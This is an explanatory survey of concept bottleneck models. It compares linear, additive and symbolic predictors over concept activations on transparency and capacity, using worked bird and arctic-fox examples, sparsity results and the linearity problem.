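# Predictors over concept activations: linear, symbolic, language-model and neural predictors compared on transparency and capacity

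## From detected concepts to a decision

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its decision in two steps. First it predicts a set of concepts from the raw input, where a concept is a property with a name people understand, such as "black wings" or "yellow belly". Then it predicts the label from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM might score "yellow belly" at 0.93, "black wings" at 0.88 and "long bill" at 0.04, then predict the species American goldfinch from these and other concept scores. A person who doubts the answer can check which properties the model detected.

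The encoder, usually a large neural network whose inner workings nobody can read, turns the photograph into concept numbers. The predictor turns those numbers into a species. It can be a weighted sum, a set of logical rules, a small neural network, or a language model that receives the concepts as text. The choice of predictor affects how complicated a relation between concepts and species the model can learn, and how much of the decision a person can check.

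In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used human-defined attributes to recognize faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. Neural networks that predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and attribute-based classification survived mainly where training examples were few. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit towards its concept. The resulting models performed nearly as well as ordinary networks on bird species and slightly better on knee x-rays.

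### The two-step model

Write x for the input, g for the encoder and f for the predictor. The model is then

c = g(x), y = f(c), or in one line y = f(g(x)).

Here c is a list of K concept activations, one number per concept. In bird identification, f returns one score per species, and the species with the highest score is the prediction. The predictor f receives information about the photograph only through c, hence the word "bottleneck".

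The two main forms of activation are soft, which is graded, typically between 0 and 1, and hard, which is either 0 or 1. Most published models use soft activations, which preserve the encoder's uncertainty and make training easier. Hard activations suit logical rules and are easier to read, but they discard information. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard model on bird species reached 75.2% accuracy with soft concepts and 63.6% with hard ones. Low values are also ambiguous, which matters for any predictor that uses negation. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), points out that a zero for "outdoors" may mean weak evidence that the scene is outdoors, positive evidence that it is indoors, or no information either way.

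A concept set is complete if it holds all the information in the input x that is relevant to the label y, so that y is independent of x given the concepts c. Real concept sets are rarely guaranteed to be complete. Suppose two species differ only in leg colour and no concept mentions legs. With correct hard activations, the two birds produce the same c, so any predictor f must give them the same output. Some designers add a side channel from x directly to y to supply the missing information, but Koh and colleagues note that this channel may also carry information about the existing concepts, so changing one activation no longer isolates that concept's effect.

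In an intervention, a person changes an activation by hand and reruns the predictor. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an x-ray is an artifact, she can correct that activation and get a new severity grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true concept values from their data. On knee x-rays, correcting just two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. An intervention only changes a number inside the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't establish causes in the world. Swelling may help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

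### The datasets

Most results on predictors come from two image collections. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on the images, one worker per annotation. The marks are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, for example, all crows are labeled as having black wings. They then kept as concepts only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

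The vote removes noise, but it also gives every bird of a species the same 112 values. Males and females of many species look different, as do young and adult birds, and the cleaned labels don't record these differences.

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) is coarser than CUB. Xian and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, collected 37,322 images of 50 animal classes from public web sources and kept the 85 attributes of an earlier dataset, such as "furry" and "has claws". These attributes describe classes rather than individual images, so AwA2 also has one row of concept values per class. CUB is harder, according to *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017), because it requires finer distinctions among more classes with fewer images. Knab and colleagues criticize CUB for its annotation biases and limited complexity.

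### Training the encoder and the predictor

The same predictor can behave differently depending on what it was trained on. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes on CUB and on 36,369 knee x-rays. Radiologists had recorded ten clinical concepts for each x-ray.

In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict those labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect output. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to the encoder's habits. In joint training both learn together by minimizing

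L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

summed over the training examples. L_Y measures the error in the label, L_C the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network with no obligation to represent the concepts at all.

| Training | What the predictor learns from | Species error, CUB | Grade error (RMSE), x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
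| Independent | true concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | output of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | output of an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Joint training closes most of the gap to the ordinary network on birds because errors in predicting the label can reshape the activations. This also encourages leakage, in which activations carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names describe. On the x-rays, a joint model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when the experimenters replaced its activations with the true values, presumably because the activations had drifted away from the concepts. The independent model was a little worse than the others without corrections but the best of the three once all ten concepts had been corrected, because its predictor had learned from true values.

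Intervening on soft activations also requires choosing what value to enter. In the sequential and joint bird models, f reads logits, raw scores without an upper or lower limit that a further function would convert into probabilities. Because no single logit is the "true" value for a present or absent concept, Koh and colleagues set it to the 5th percentile of its training values for an absent concept and to the 95th for a present one. When they fed f probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the joint model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

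### Capacity, and the arctic fox

The capacity of a predictor is the range of relations between concepts and labels that it can express. K hard concepts, each either present or absent, allow 2^K combinations. A yes-or-no decision rule assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2^(2^K) possible rules. With three concepts, there are 8 combinations and 256 rules. A lookup table with 8 entries can express all 256. A predictor that uses only one concept can express 8 of them: always yes, always no, and, for each of the three concepts, yes only when it is present or yes only when it is absent. Other predictors fall between these extremes. Soft activations allow more rules, because a rule can then depend on how strongly a concept is present.

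An example from Vemuri and colleagues shows why this matters. Arctic foxes have white fur or brown fur depending on their surroundings, and the relation is an exclusive or (XOR), true when exactly one of the two holds. Adding pointed ears as a third concept gives a small rule on which to try out any predictor: an animal is an arctic fox if it has pointed ears and either white or brown fur, but not both. In symbols, with e for pointed ears, w for white fur and b for brown fur,

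y = e AND (w XOR b).

| Pointed ears (e) | White fur (w) | Brown fur (b) | Arctic fox (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This toy rule isn't meant to be zoologically accurate, but it is useful because the effect of white fur depends on the animal's other features. If the animal has pointed ears, adding white fur changes the answer from no to yes when it has no brown fur, and from yes to no when it does. Without pointed ears, adding white fur doesn't change the answer.

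In AwA2, and in CUB after the majority vote, every class has a single row of concept values, so the labels cannot represent a class that is sometimes white and sometimes brown. Variation within a class reaches the predictor only through the encoder's activations, which differ from image to image. Extra capacity may therefore help less when researchers compare predictors on these datasets than it does in the fox example.

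### What a reader can check

Transparency here means how far a reader can compute, inspect and foresee what the predictor does with the concepts, though the word has been used more loosely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated three notions of transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure and has little bearing on how a finished predictor reaches a decision. For predictors over concepts, it helps to turn these ideas into three questions.

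A reader can compute the fox table's output by hand with one lookup. A weighted sum over CUB's 112 concepts takes 112 easy multiplications to score one species and 22,400 to score all 200. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" for such a calculation is subjective. Researchers who want models that a reader can compute by hand tend to limit their size directly. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees.

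A reader may be able to compute one of a predictor's outputs by hand without being able to inspect the whole predictor. In a decision tree, for example, the path for one input may be five questions long while the full tree has thousands of branches. A reader who follows that path understands one decision but knows very little about how the tree handles other inputs.

Every intervention raises the question of whether a reader can foresee the effect of changing one concept. With the fox rule, a person can, but only after checking the other two concepts. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) gives a formal counterpart called inference equivariance, which requires two routes to agree for every input. In the first, the model's input is translated into the person's own terms, and the person reasons to an answer. In the second, the model runs on the same input,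 and its output is translated into the person's terms.

Covering every input is difficult when there are many concepts. Three hard concepts allow 8 cases, but 112 allow about 5 × 10^33, far too many to try. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proves that the number of steps stays below an exponential in the number of input features only if a smaller set of concepts preserves the information the task needs and those concepts translate soundly into the person's terms. Even then, a reader facing a hundred concepts needs some regularity in the predictor, such as a weight that always pushes in the same direction, to predict the effect of a change without testing each case.

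Knowing the type of predictor is not enough to answer any of the questions. Lipton warns that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently transparent, and that large ones may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability also depends on the inputs, because concept names give meaning to a predictor's parts only to the extent that the activations measure the named concepts.

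Many systems show users an explanation along with the decision. That explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. If a model labels an animal an arctic fox and prints "white fur and pointed ears", the explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the predictor relied on some other concept. The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Measuring that degree remains difficult because researchers have to rely on indirect tests whose results can vary with the task and the model, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports.

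If the predictor f over concepts is a short rule or a small table of weights, one can print f itself as the explanation, which is then faithful to f by construction. This guarantee does not cover the encoder g. If g has learned to output "white fur" in response to snow, the explanation will contain the same mistake even though it describes f exactly.

### Which predictors researchers use

Knab and colleagues sort CBMs by four modules: input, concepts, output and training. The predictor belongs to the output module, and they distinguish five named types of predictor plus a miscellaneous group. The counts below are from the predictor column of their 108-row main table.

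| Predictor | How it decides | Works | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds up weighted concepts | 70 | 2020 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | passes concepts through stacked layers of a small neural network | 16 | 2021 |
| Linear and MLP together | uses both | 1 | 2024 |
| Symbolic | applies logical rules or another symbolic structure | 6 | 2024 |
| Graph network | exchanges information between linked concepts | 3 | 2024 |
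| Language model | reads the concepts as text | 3 | 2025 |
| Miscellaneous | various | 9 | 2024 |

Linear predictors, also called linear heads, make up about 65% of the total. All 21 works from 2023 or earlier use a linear predictor or an MLP. Other types are rare and appear only in works from 2024 onward.

The categories are approximate. The table lists Koh and colleagues under "linear", which is correct for their bird model, but their x-ray model used a three-layer MLP. It lists Vemuri and colleagues under "symbolic", although their model feeds the outputs of its logic gates into a final linear layer. Habit may partly explain why linear predictors are so common in the publications counted, but there is also a stated reason. Vemuri and colleagues, who want to move beyond the linear layer, explain that designers deliberately keep the step from concepts to classes simple so that anyone can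 read a concept's importance directly from its weight.

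## Linear heads: adding up weighted concepts

A linear head gives each class a score by multiplying every concept activation by a weight and adding up the results. For class k and concepts j = 1 to K,

s_k = Σ_j w_kj · c_j + b_k.

The weight w_kj sets how strongly concept j counts for or against class k. The bias b_k is a starting score that doesn't depend on the input. The model turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results over all classes. This leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. Koh and colleagues used this kind of head for their bird model in 2020, and *Show and Tell* (2025), a CBM that also locates each concept in the image, uses the same formula.

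### A decision in numbers

We use the goldfinch photograph from the first section, with "yellow belly" at 0.93, "black wings" at 0.88 and "long bill" at 0.04. We add a fourth concept, "streaked breast", at 0.10, and assume the only possible species are American goldfinch and yellow warbler. The weights below are invented.

| Concept | Activation | Goldfinch weight | Goldfinch contribution | Warbler weight | Warbler contribution |
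|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.93 | 3 | 2.79 | 3 | 2.79 |
| Black wings | 0.88 | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −1.76 |
| Long bill | 0.04 | −1 | −0.04 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Streaked breast | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Bias | | | −1.00 | | −1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **3.31** | | **0.19** |

Goldfinch scores 3.12 higher, which softmax converts to a probability of about 96%. A concept's contribution to a class score is its activation times its weight for that class. The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the score, so the table shows everything the head computed.

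The concept that adds most to a bird's score may not affect which of the two birds the model predicts. "Yellow belly" adds 2.79 to the goldfinch's score, more than any other concept, but it adds the same amount to the warbler's. "Black wings" moves the two scores apart by 3.52. An explanation that lists only the winner's contributions would put "yellow belly" at the top, so a reader who wants to know why the model predicted one species over the other has to subtract one species' contributions from the other's.

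The effects of interventions are easy to predict. If a person decides that the wings aren't black and sets that activation to 0, the goldfinch's score falls to 1.55, the warbler's rises to 1.95, and the prediction changes. Raising the activation of concept j by δ changes the score of class k by w_kj · δ, whatever the other activations are.

### Keeping the list of concepts short

Four concepts fit in a small table, but most heads have far more. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) introduced a way to build CBMs without human concept labels. The method uses the language model GPT-3 to list the features of each class, then trains a layer of concept activations to follow the scores of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this produced 4,505 concepts and a head with about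 4.5 million weights.

To make such a head readable, they trained it to be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are exactly zero. Training minimizes

Σ_i CE(W·c_i + b, y_i) + λ · Σ_kj [α · |w_kj| + (1 − α) · w_kj² / 2].

The first sum runs over the training images. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The second sum is the elastic-net penalty, which increases the loss for every nonzero weight. λ sets the penalty's overall strength, and α divides it between the absolute value of the weight and its square.

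The absolute-value term sets some weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight from zero to a small value δ adds about λ · α · δ to the penalty. If the move reduces the prediction error by less than that, the weight stays at zero. A squared penalty alone would add almost nothing near zero, so it would shrink weights without removing them. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99 and chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights, or 0.7% to 15% of the head, depending on the dataset.

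Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turned this count into a standard measure. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) · Σ_k Σ_j 1[w_kj ≠ 0],

where C is the number of classes and the bracket counts 1 for each non-zero weight. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can inspect five concepts without much effort. They also retrained the label-free model at that level. Together with the original results, this shows how accuracy changes with the length of the list:

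| Non-zero weights per class | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.51% | 60.30% |
| 25 to 35 | 74.31% | 71.95% |
| No sparsity constraint | 74.25% | 74.09% |

The first row comes from Srivastava and colleagues and the other two from Oikarinen and colleagues. Limiting an unconstrained head to about 30 concepts lowers accuracy by 2 points on ImageNet and 4.6 points on Places365, a collection of scenes. It doesn't lower accuracy on CUB, where the unconstrained head overfits. Going from 30 concepts to 5 lowers accuracy much more for this model, by 12 points on ImageNet and 21 on CUB.

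That loss depends on the encoder as well as the head. Srivastava and colleagues trained a concept layer using an object detector that marked where concepts appeared in each training image. With that layer's activations, a head with five concepts per class reached 75.79% accuracy on CUB and 73.15% on ImageNet. Allowing up to 30 concepts improved accuracy little. Better concept detection seems to have provided most of the accuracy that the label-free model gained from extra concepts.

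A designer might instead leave the head dense and show users only the five largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by keeping only the five largest weights for each bird species and checking which predictions changed. In the label-free model, 49.21% of predictions changed, compared with 81.40% in LaBo and 98.34% in LM4CV, two other CBMs without a limit on effective concepts. In their own model, trained at an NEC of 5, only 0.12% changed. A top-five list therefore describes the decision faithfully only if the head has few other weights.

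Readable weights also let people repair a model by hand. The label-free model had mistaken a hamper for a shopping basket. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that hampers are more often woven, so they increased the weight from the concept "made of rope or string" to the class "hamper" by Δw and reduced its weight to "shopping basket" by the same amount. This changes the gap between the two scores by 2 · Δw · c, where c is the concept's activation, so they could calculate the Δw needed to correct the prediction. The same edit affects every other image in which that concept is active. Five such edits, to ten weights in all, corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong.

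How many weights to keep is still a somewhat arbitrary choice. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) criticizes setting the sparsity threshold by hand for each application and proposes inferring which concepts are present in each image instead. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) also makes the activations sparse rather than the weights. This limits how many concepts contribute to the prediction for one image, but a class may still use many concepts across different images. Papers also differ on which weights they treat as zero. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) treats any weight smaller than 0.01 as near zero, whereas the NEC counts every weight that isn't exactly zero.

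### When weights mislead

A linear head's arithmetic is exact, but a single weight can give a false impression of what a concept does, often because concepts are correlated. Suppose "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" always have the same activation in the training data. Weights of 3 and 0 then give the same scores as 0 and 3, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2, although the last pair makes a yellow breast look like evidence against the species. The elastic net penalizes 5 and −2 more heavily because their absolute values add up to 7 instead of 3. Its absolute-value term is the same for the other three pairs, so only the small squared term favours the even split.

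When Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without filtering GPT-3's list of concepts, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". Their filters remove near-duplicates and concepts that restate a class name, but many related concepts remain. Training again on ImageNet with a newly generated concept list barely changed accuracy, from 71.95% to 71.89%, although the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably. For one image, both models used "wipes" and "toiletries" but with different contributions. Each model's concepts and weights accurately show the arithmetic behind its decisions, but the same evidence may not matter in the other model.

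Weights are also hard to compare when activations have different scales. If an encoder's output for "black wings" runs from −10 to 10, a weight of 0.5 can move the score by 10 points. If "yellow belly" runs from 0 to 1, a weight of 3 can move it by only 3. The usual fix is to standardize each activation by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. Oikarinen and colleagues do this, as does *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026). Each weight is then the change in score when its activation rises by one standard deviation.

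Standardizing changes the meaning of zero, however. Suppose "rosy breast" is present in 20% of training images and has a weight of −2 for red-headed woodpecker. With hard activations of 0 and 1, absence contributes 0 and presence contributes −2. The standard deviation is 0.4, so after standardizing, absence becomes −0.5, presence becomes 2 and the equivalent weight is −0.8. Absence now contributes +0.4 and presence −1.6. The bias falls by 0.4 to compensate, so every prediction stays the same, but the explanation can now include "NOT a rosy breast" as evidence for the woodpecker.

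Explanations in some models often rely on absent concepts. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues found that absent concepts supplied 23.10% of the top-five contributions in the label-free model, compared with 0.56% in their own. Absence can be good evidence, for example when a crest is the only difference between two species. But most birds lack most features, so a reader may learn little about the bird in the picture from a list of missing ones.

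### Accuracy with random concepts

High accuracy is weak evidence that concept activations measure the concepts they are named after. Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated this with random "concepts". A backbone (a pretrained network left unchanged) turned each image into a list of features. The concept layer multiplied those features by random numbers, and a sparse linear head learned to classify the images from the results. They used 512 random "concepts" for CUB and 4,096 for ImageNet.

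| Concept layer | CUB, NEC 5 | CUB, average over NEC 5 to 30 | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average over NEC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.91% | 73.44% | 41.49% | 61.97% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.51% | 69.11% | 60.30% | 67.92% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 75.82% | 73.15% | 73.98% |

On CUB, the random layer beat the label-free model both at five concepts per class and on average. On ImageNet, it was far behind the label-free model at five concepts per class, but only 6 points behind on average.

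Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a small NEC controls leakage, because random concepts lose accuracy quickly when the head can use only a few of them. Their ImageNet results support this. Their results on CUB, the bird dataset, support it much less, with random concepts only 7 points behind the best model at an NEC of 5. The backbone probably explains the difference, since it had already learned to identify the species in CUB, and even random mixtures of its features carried a lot of information about them. With such a backbone, five concepts per class can still leak the label. When CLIP's image network was the backbone instead, the accuracy of random concepts on CUB fell to 25.37% at an NEC of 5, against 60.38% for VLG-CBM.

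### The linearity problem

Simple algebra shows how meaningless concepts can work so well. Let z be the list of d features from the backbone. In many recent CBMs, each concept activation is itself a weighted sum of these features, so c = Az for some table of numbers A with one row per concept. The head then computes

s = Wc + b = W(Az) + b = (WA)z + b.

The product WA is a single matrix of weights on the features z, so the model gives the same scores as a linear classifier on z with no concept layer.

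With enough independent concepts, the head can imitate any such classifier. Suppose someone wants the scores Vz. If A contains at least d independent rows, there is a table A⁺ that undoes it, so that A⁺Az = z for every z. Setting W = VA⁺ gives

WAz = VA⁺Az = Vz.

This calculation doesn't use the concepts' names. Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the two "concepts" are c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. If the head gives them weights 2 and 1, the score is 2c₁ + c₂ = 3z₁ + z₂. The score is the same whether the designer calls c₁ and c₂ "pointed ears" and "white fur" or "Tuesday" and "inflation".

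A table of random numbers with at least d rows almost always has the independence this requires. If there are fewer concepts than features, the imitation is imperfect but improves steadily. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with K random concepts, the average squared error in imitating one score is at most

m · (1 − K/d) · ‖v‖²,

where v holds the weights of the classifier to be imitated, ‖v‖² is the sum of their squares, and m is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The factor 1 − K/d arises because K random directions capture, on average, a share K/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Half as many random concepts as features halve the bound. A limit on non-zero weights makes imitation harder, because W = VA⁺ will usually need most of its weights.

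Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) named this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it with concept lists unrelated to the images. One list contained terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes", and another contained 2,500 random strings of letters. On ImageNet100, which has 100 classes, linear CBMs reached more than 85% accuracy with either list.

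The algebra shows that the accuracy of such models need not depend on the choice of concepts. This is a narrower claim than that of Tapli and colleagues, who describe the models as ignoring the concept layer. An encoder of the form Az can still detect white fur well, and the contribution of "white fur" is then meaningful even though the whole model reduces to one linear classifier. But someone has to check the concept activations directly, because the model's accuracy on the labels doesn't show whether they are correct.

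The remedy that Tapli and colleagues propose is a non-linear encoder. The paper's abstract places the new layer between the activations and the classifier, but the method puts it inside the encoder, so the head remains a weighted sum. The encoder computes

c = A₂ · ReLU(A₁z),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. They train it to reproduce the similarity scores that a separate vision-language model gives for each image and concept. To recover some of the accuracy this costs, they use distillation, which here means training the head to imitate a linear classifier that works directly on z as well as to predict the correct labels. That classifier scored 91.30% on ImageNet100, and the CBMs with relevant concepts scored as follows:

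| Encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

Without distillation, the non-linear layer lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and distillation recovers about 3 of them. The benefit of the layer is that accuracy depends on the concepts. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the relevant concepts with random strings, the linear model was hardly affected, but the non-linear model lost roughly 25 points and its results varied more between training runs.

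With meaningless concepts, accuracy falls 25 points from about 85% but is still around 60%, on a task where guessing would get 1%. The algebra may explain this. Write h for the hidden values ReLU(A₁z). The head computes WA₂h, so W and A₂ merge into one table, just as W and A did before, and the model is a linear classifier on h. The concepts now matter because training on them shapes A₁, which determines what information h retains. Random strings also shape A₁, since the vision-language model assigns each string a similarity score that varies with the image. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models need further tests for leakage.

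They also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring the entropy of the vision-language model's scores. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out for each image and high when the scores are spread evenly. With SAIL, relevant concepts on ImageNet100 scored 3.660 and Roman law terms scored 4.504. With CLIP, the two lists scored almost the same, at 4.479 and 4.480, and on CUB the Roman law terms scored slightly better than real bird attributes. A low entropy may therefore reflect the choice of vision-language model as much as the relevance of the concepts.

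### What a weighted sum cannot express

A linear head has limited capacity even when the concept activations are perfect. It cannot represent the rule from the first section that an animal is an arctic fox if it has pointed ears and fur that is either white or brown, but not both.

Consider only animals with pointed ears. Let a be the bias plus the weight for pointed ears, p the weight for white fur and q the weight for brown fur. The model answers "arctic fox" when the score is above zero. To get all four cases right, it must satisfy

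- neither colour: a ≤ 0
- white only: a + p > 0
- brown only: a + q > 0
- both colours: a + p + q ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle lines gives 2a + p + q > 0, but adding the first and last gives 2a + p + q ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. Giving "arctic fox" and "other animal" separate scores doesn't help, because the difference between two weighted sums is another weighted sum. Soft activations don't help either, since they include these four cases.

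A linear head can still classify seven of the eight rows of the fox table correctly. The score 2e + w + b − 2.5, with e for pointed ears, w for white fur and b for brown fur, fails only for animals with pointed ears and both colours. If such animals are rare in the test data, the error will barely lower the accuracy.

Adding a fourth concept m, "both white and brown fur", makes it possible to express the missing case. The score 2e + w + b − 2m − 2.5 is then correct in all eight rows. It is hard to know which combinations to add, since the 112 concepts in CUB form 6,216 pairs. Some symbolic predictors build such combinations with logic gates that express "either but not both". Mixtures of linear formulas can use one sum for white animals and another for the rest.

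The fox rule is far from exceptional. A yes-or-no rule that a weighted sum and a cut-off can express is known as a threshold function. With two hard concepts, all rules qualify except XOR and its opposite, "both or neither". The share then falls quickly:

| Hard concepts | Possible rules | Rules a linear head can express | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
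| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |

*Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) points out that nobody knows exactly how many rules a linear head can express for an arbitrary number of concepts. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (2020) proves that, as the number of concepts n grows, the count approaches twice the number of ways to choose n items from 2^n − 1. With 112 concepts, this comes to roughly 2^12,000 of the 2^(5 × 10^33) possible rules.

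These shares exaggerate the practical loss, because most of the possible rules are arbitrary tables of answers that no real classification task would need. AwA2 and the cleaned CUB data have a single row of concept values per class, so a linear head can classify them perfectly from the true concepts, provided that no two classes share a row. The head can give each class a weight of +1 for every concept in its row, a weight of −1 for every concept missing from it, and a bias of minus the number of concepts in the row. A class's score is then minus the number of concepts on which the input disagrees with its row, so the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below 0. On these datasets, more expressive predictors can help only by handling the encoder's errors and soft values better, or by using leaked information.

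### A separate curve for each concept

A straight line can also be the wrong shape for a single concept. Suppose a species has a bill of medium length, and the activation for "long bill" rises with the length of the bill. A linear head has to treat a longer bill as always better or always worse evidence for the species. A neural additive model can instead give the highest contribution to values in the middle. It replaces each product of weight and activation with a learned curve:

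s_k = Σ_j h_kj(c_j) + b_k.

Each h_kj is a small neural network whose only input is one concept activation. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, counts neural additive models among designs interpretable by construction. A person can plot each h_kj as a curve, read off the contribution at any activation and add up the contributions as before. Predicting the effect of an intervention takes slightly more work than with a linear head, because the effect depends on the concept's starting activation, though still not on the other concepts.

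When activations are hard, the additive model is equivalent to a linear head. Each concept has only two values, so a straight line can replace its curve by passing through the same two points.

The curves cannot express the fox rule either. For an animal with pointed ears, suppose absent and present white fur contribute W₀ and W₁ to the score, absent and present brown fur contribute B₀ and B₁, and everything else contributes a. The single-colour cases require a + W₁ + B₀ > 0 and a + W₀ + B₁ > 0, while the other two require a + W₀ + B₀ ≤ 0 and a + W₁ + B₁ ≤ 0. Adding the left-hand sides of either pair gives 2a + W₀ + W₁ + B₀ + B₁, which cannot be both positive and at most zero. To represent the rule, a predictor needs at least one term that depends on both colours together.

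## Symbolic predictors: deciding by rules

A symbolic predictor applies logical rules to the concepts. The rule for a class usually lists a few alternatives, each requiring some concepts to be present and others absent. White fur can count for an arctic fox when brown fur is absent and against one when brown fur is present, which is impossible in a weighted sum over the same concepts.

### The fox rule as a formula and as a tree

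Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". With e for pointed ears, w for white fur and b for brown fur, the fox rule from the first section becomes

y = (e ∧ w ∧ ¬b) ∨ (e ∧ ¬w ∧ b).

Each bracket is a conjunction, which holds only if all its conditions hold. The whole formula is a disjunction, which holds if at least one bracket does. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form (DNF). Many methods that derive rules from neural networks produce formulas in this form, including *NEUROLOGIC* (2025).

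A fox in its brown summer coat has pointed ears and no white fur (e = 1, w = 0, b = 1). The first conjunction fails because it requires white fur. The second holds, so the answer is "arctic fox".

A decision tree expresses the same rule as a sequence of checks, in which each result determines the next check:

- Pointed ears absent: other animal.
- Pointed ears present: check white fur.
  - White fur present: check brown fur. If present, other animal. If absent, arctic fox.
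  - White fur absent: check brown fur. If present, arctic fox. If absent, other animal.

The brown fox passes through three checks and ends at "arctic fox". An animal without pointed ears needs only one check. Every path that ends at "arctic fox" corresponds to a conjunction, so a reader can turn a tree into a DNF by copying out those paths. This tree has two such paths, which match the two brackets in the formula.

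### How long a rule can get

Any yes-or-no rule over hard concepts can be written as a DNF. Each row of the rule's truth table where the answer is yes gets a conjunction that matches only that row, and the conjunctions are joined with ∨. A tree that checks every concept can also give any answer for any row. Both forms can therefore express all 256 rules over three concepts, while a linear head can express 104.

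Some of these rules are extremely long. A parity rule, for example, is true when an odd number of concepts is present. Adding or removing one concept turns an odd number into an even one, so a conjunction in the rule's DNF that left out a concept would also be true in a case where the rule is false. Each conjunction must therefore include every concept, as either present or absent, and so covers only one of the 2^K combinations of K concepts. Half of those combinations have an odd number of concepts present, so the DNF needs 2^(K−1) conjunctions, which is 4 for three concepts, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty. For the same reason, every path in a decision tree for parity has to check all K concepts, so the tree has 2^K endpoints.

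Length also depends on the form of the rule. If XOR is available as a basic operation, parity over twenty concepts takes only 19 XORs. A DNF can also be much shorter than a tree. For example, a rule might output "yes" if both concepts in at least one of ten separate pairs are present. The DNF has ten two-concept conjunctions. A tree can output "no" only after its path has tested a missing concept in every pair. There are 2^10 ways to choose one missing concept from each pair, and each needs its own endpoint, so the tree has at least 1,024 endpoints for "no".

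Weighted sums raise the same problem in more realistic cases than parity, which is an unlikely rule for bird species. Suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has at least 17 of 20 typical features. A linear head can express this rule with 20 equal weights and a cut-off. The DNF needs 1,140 conjunctions, one for each choice of 17 features.

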